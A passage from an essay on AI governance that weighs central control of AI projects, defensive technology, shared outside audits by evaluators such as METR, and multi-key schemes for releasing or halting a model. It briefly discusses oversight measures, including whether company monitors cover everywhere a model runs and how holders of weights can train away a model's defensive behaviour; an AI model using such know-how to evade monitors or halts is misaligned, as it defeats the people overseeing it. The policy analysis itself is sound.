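The case for central control is strongest in fields like engineered biology, where one small group could kill millions. Each additional actor with a capable system adds to the risk, and a secure central project keeps the number of such actors low. But the project's lead may not last long. Davidson and colleagues note that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, so less wealthy groups can often match a frontier model one or two years later. The project would have to use that time to prepare vaccines and other defences, or else prevent others from catching up, which would require much more power.

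Forethought suggests ways to limit a single project's power, such as letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and barring the project from political lobbying. But a project that became powerful enough could ignore those rules, whereas a company in a competitive market can't choose to stop facing competition.

#### Defensive technology

Goertzel describes OpenAI's plan as continuing to develop AI while making sure defence improves faster than attack. Under this plan, a stronger government institution would contribute classified intelligence and weapons expertise but could not block a release. Goertzel replies that anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its defensive behaviour, and that whoever deploys a model decides what it is for.

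The first objection applies to open or stolen weights, so it is also an argument for keeping weights closed. Goertzel's network would rely on defence too, with thousands of participants finding and repairing faults. A closed developer can supply some of the same protection to everyone. While testing its restrictions in September, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software uses, which attackers could have exploited to run code on other people's systems.

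Brotli's developers had fixed the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a new version until OpenAI reported it. Defence therefore requires people to install fixes as well as find faults. A less scrupulous owner of the same agents could also have kept the discovery secret to use in an attack.

### Arrangements in between

Several developers can stay separate and closed but submit to the same outside audit. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. An evaluator that sees all four can tell whether one has fallen behind the others on safety, which no company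 can do alone.

Such an audit has to cover more than the finished model. Apollo Research, now one of OpenAI's evaluators and so an interested party, argues that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere the model runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* proposes that outsiders also check whether a company has adequate evidence for its claims about risk.

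Shared audit has its own weakness, because METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a fault that its methods miss could go unnoticed at both. Both companies plan to use several evaluators, which reduces that risk if the evaluators' methods differ. But all evaluators depend on continued access, and a company that grants it voluntarily may withdraw it after a bad report. A law could make access permanent, guarantee evaluators the right to publish, and let a regulator halt training based on their findings.

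Developers could also give up sole control without joining an open network. Suppose a developer, a regulator and an independent evaluator each held one of three keys, and releasing a model required any two. If each had an independent 10% chance of approving a dangerous release, the chance of at least two approving it would be 2.8%. This arrangement would be decentralised in the strict sense, and the regulator could act for the public without people having to own tokens.

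Stopping the system could follow a different rule. Any one of the three could be allowed to halt it for a day, but extending the halt would require two. If each had a 5% chance of halting it by mistake in a given month, about 14% of months would have at least one false alarm. Losing a day is acceptable if the system is dangerous, but the arrangement would still fail if the developer kept a second copy of the weights.
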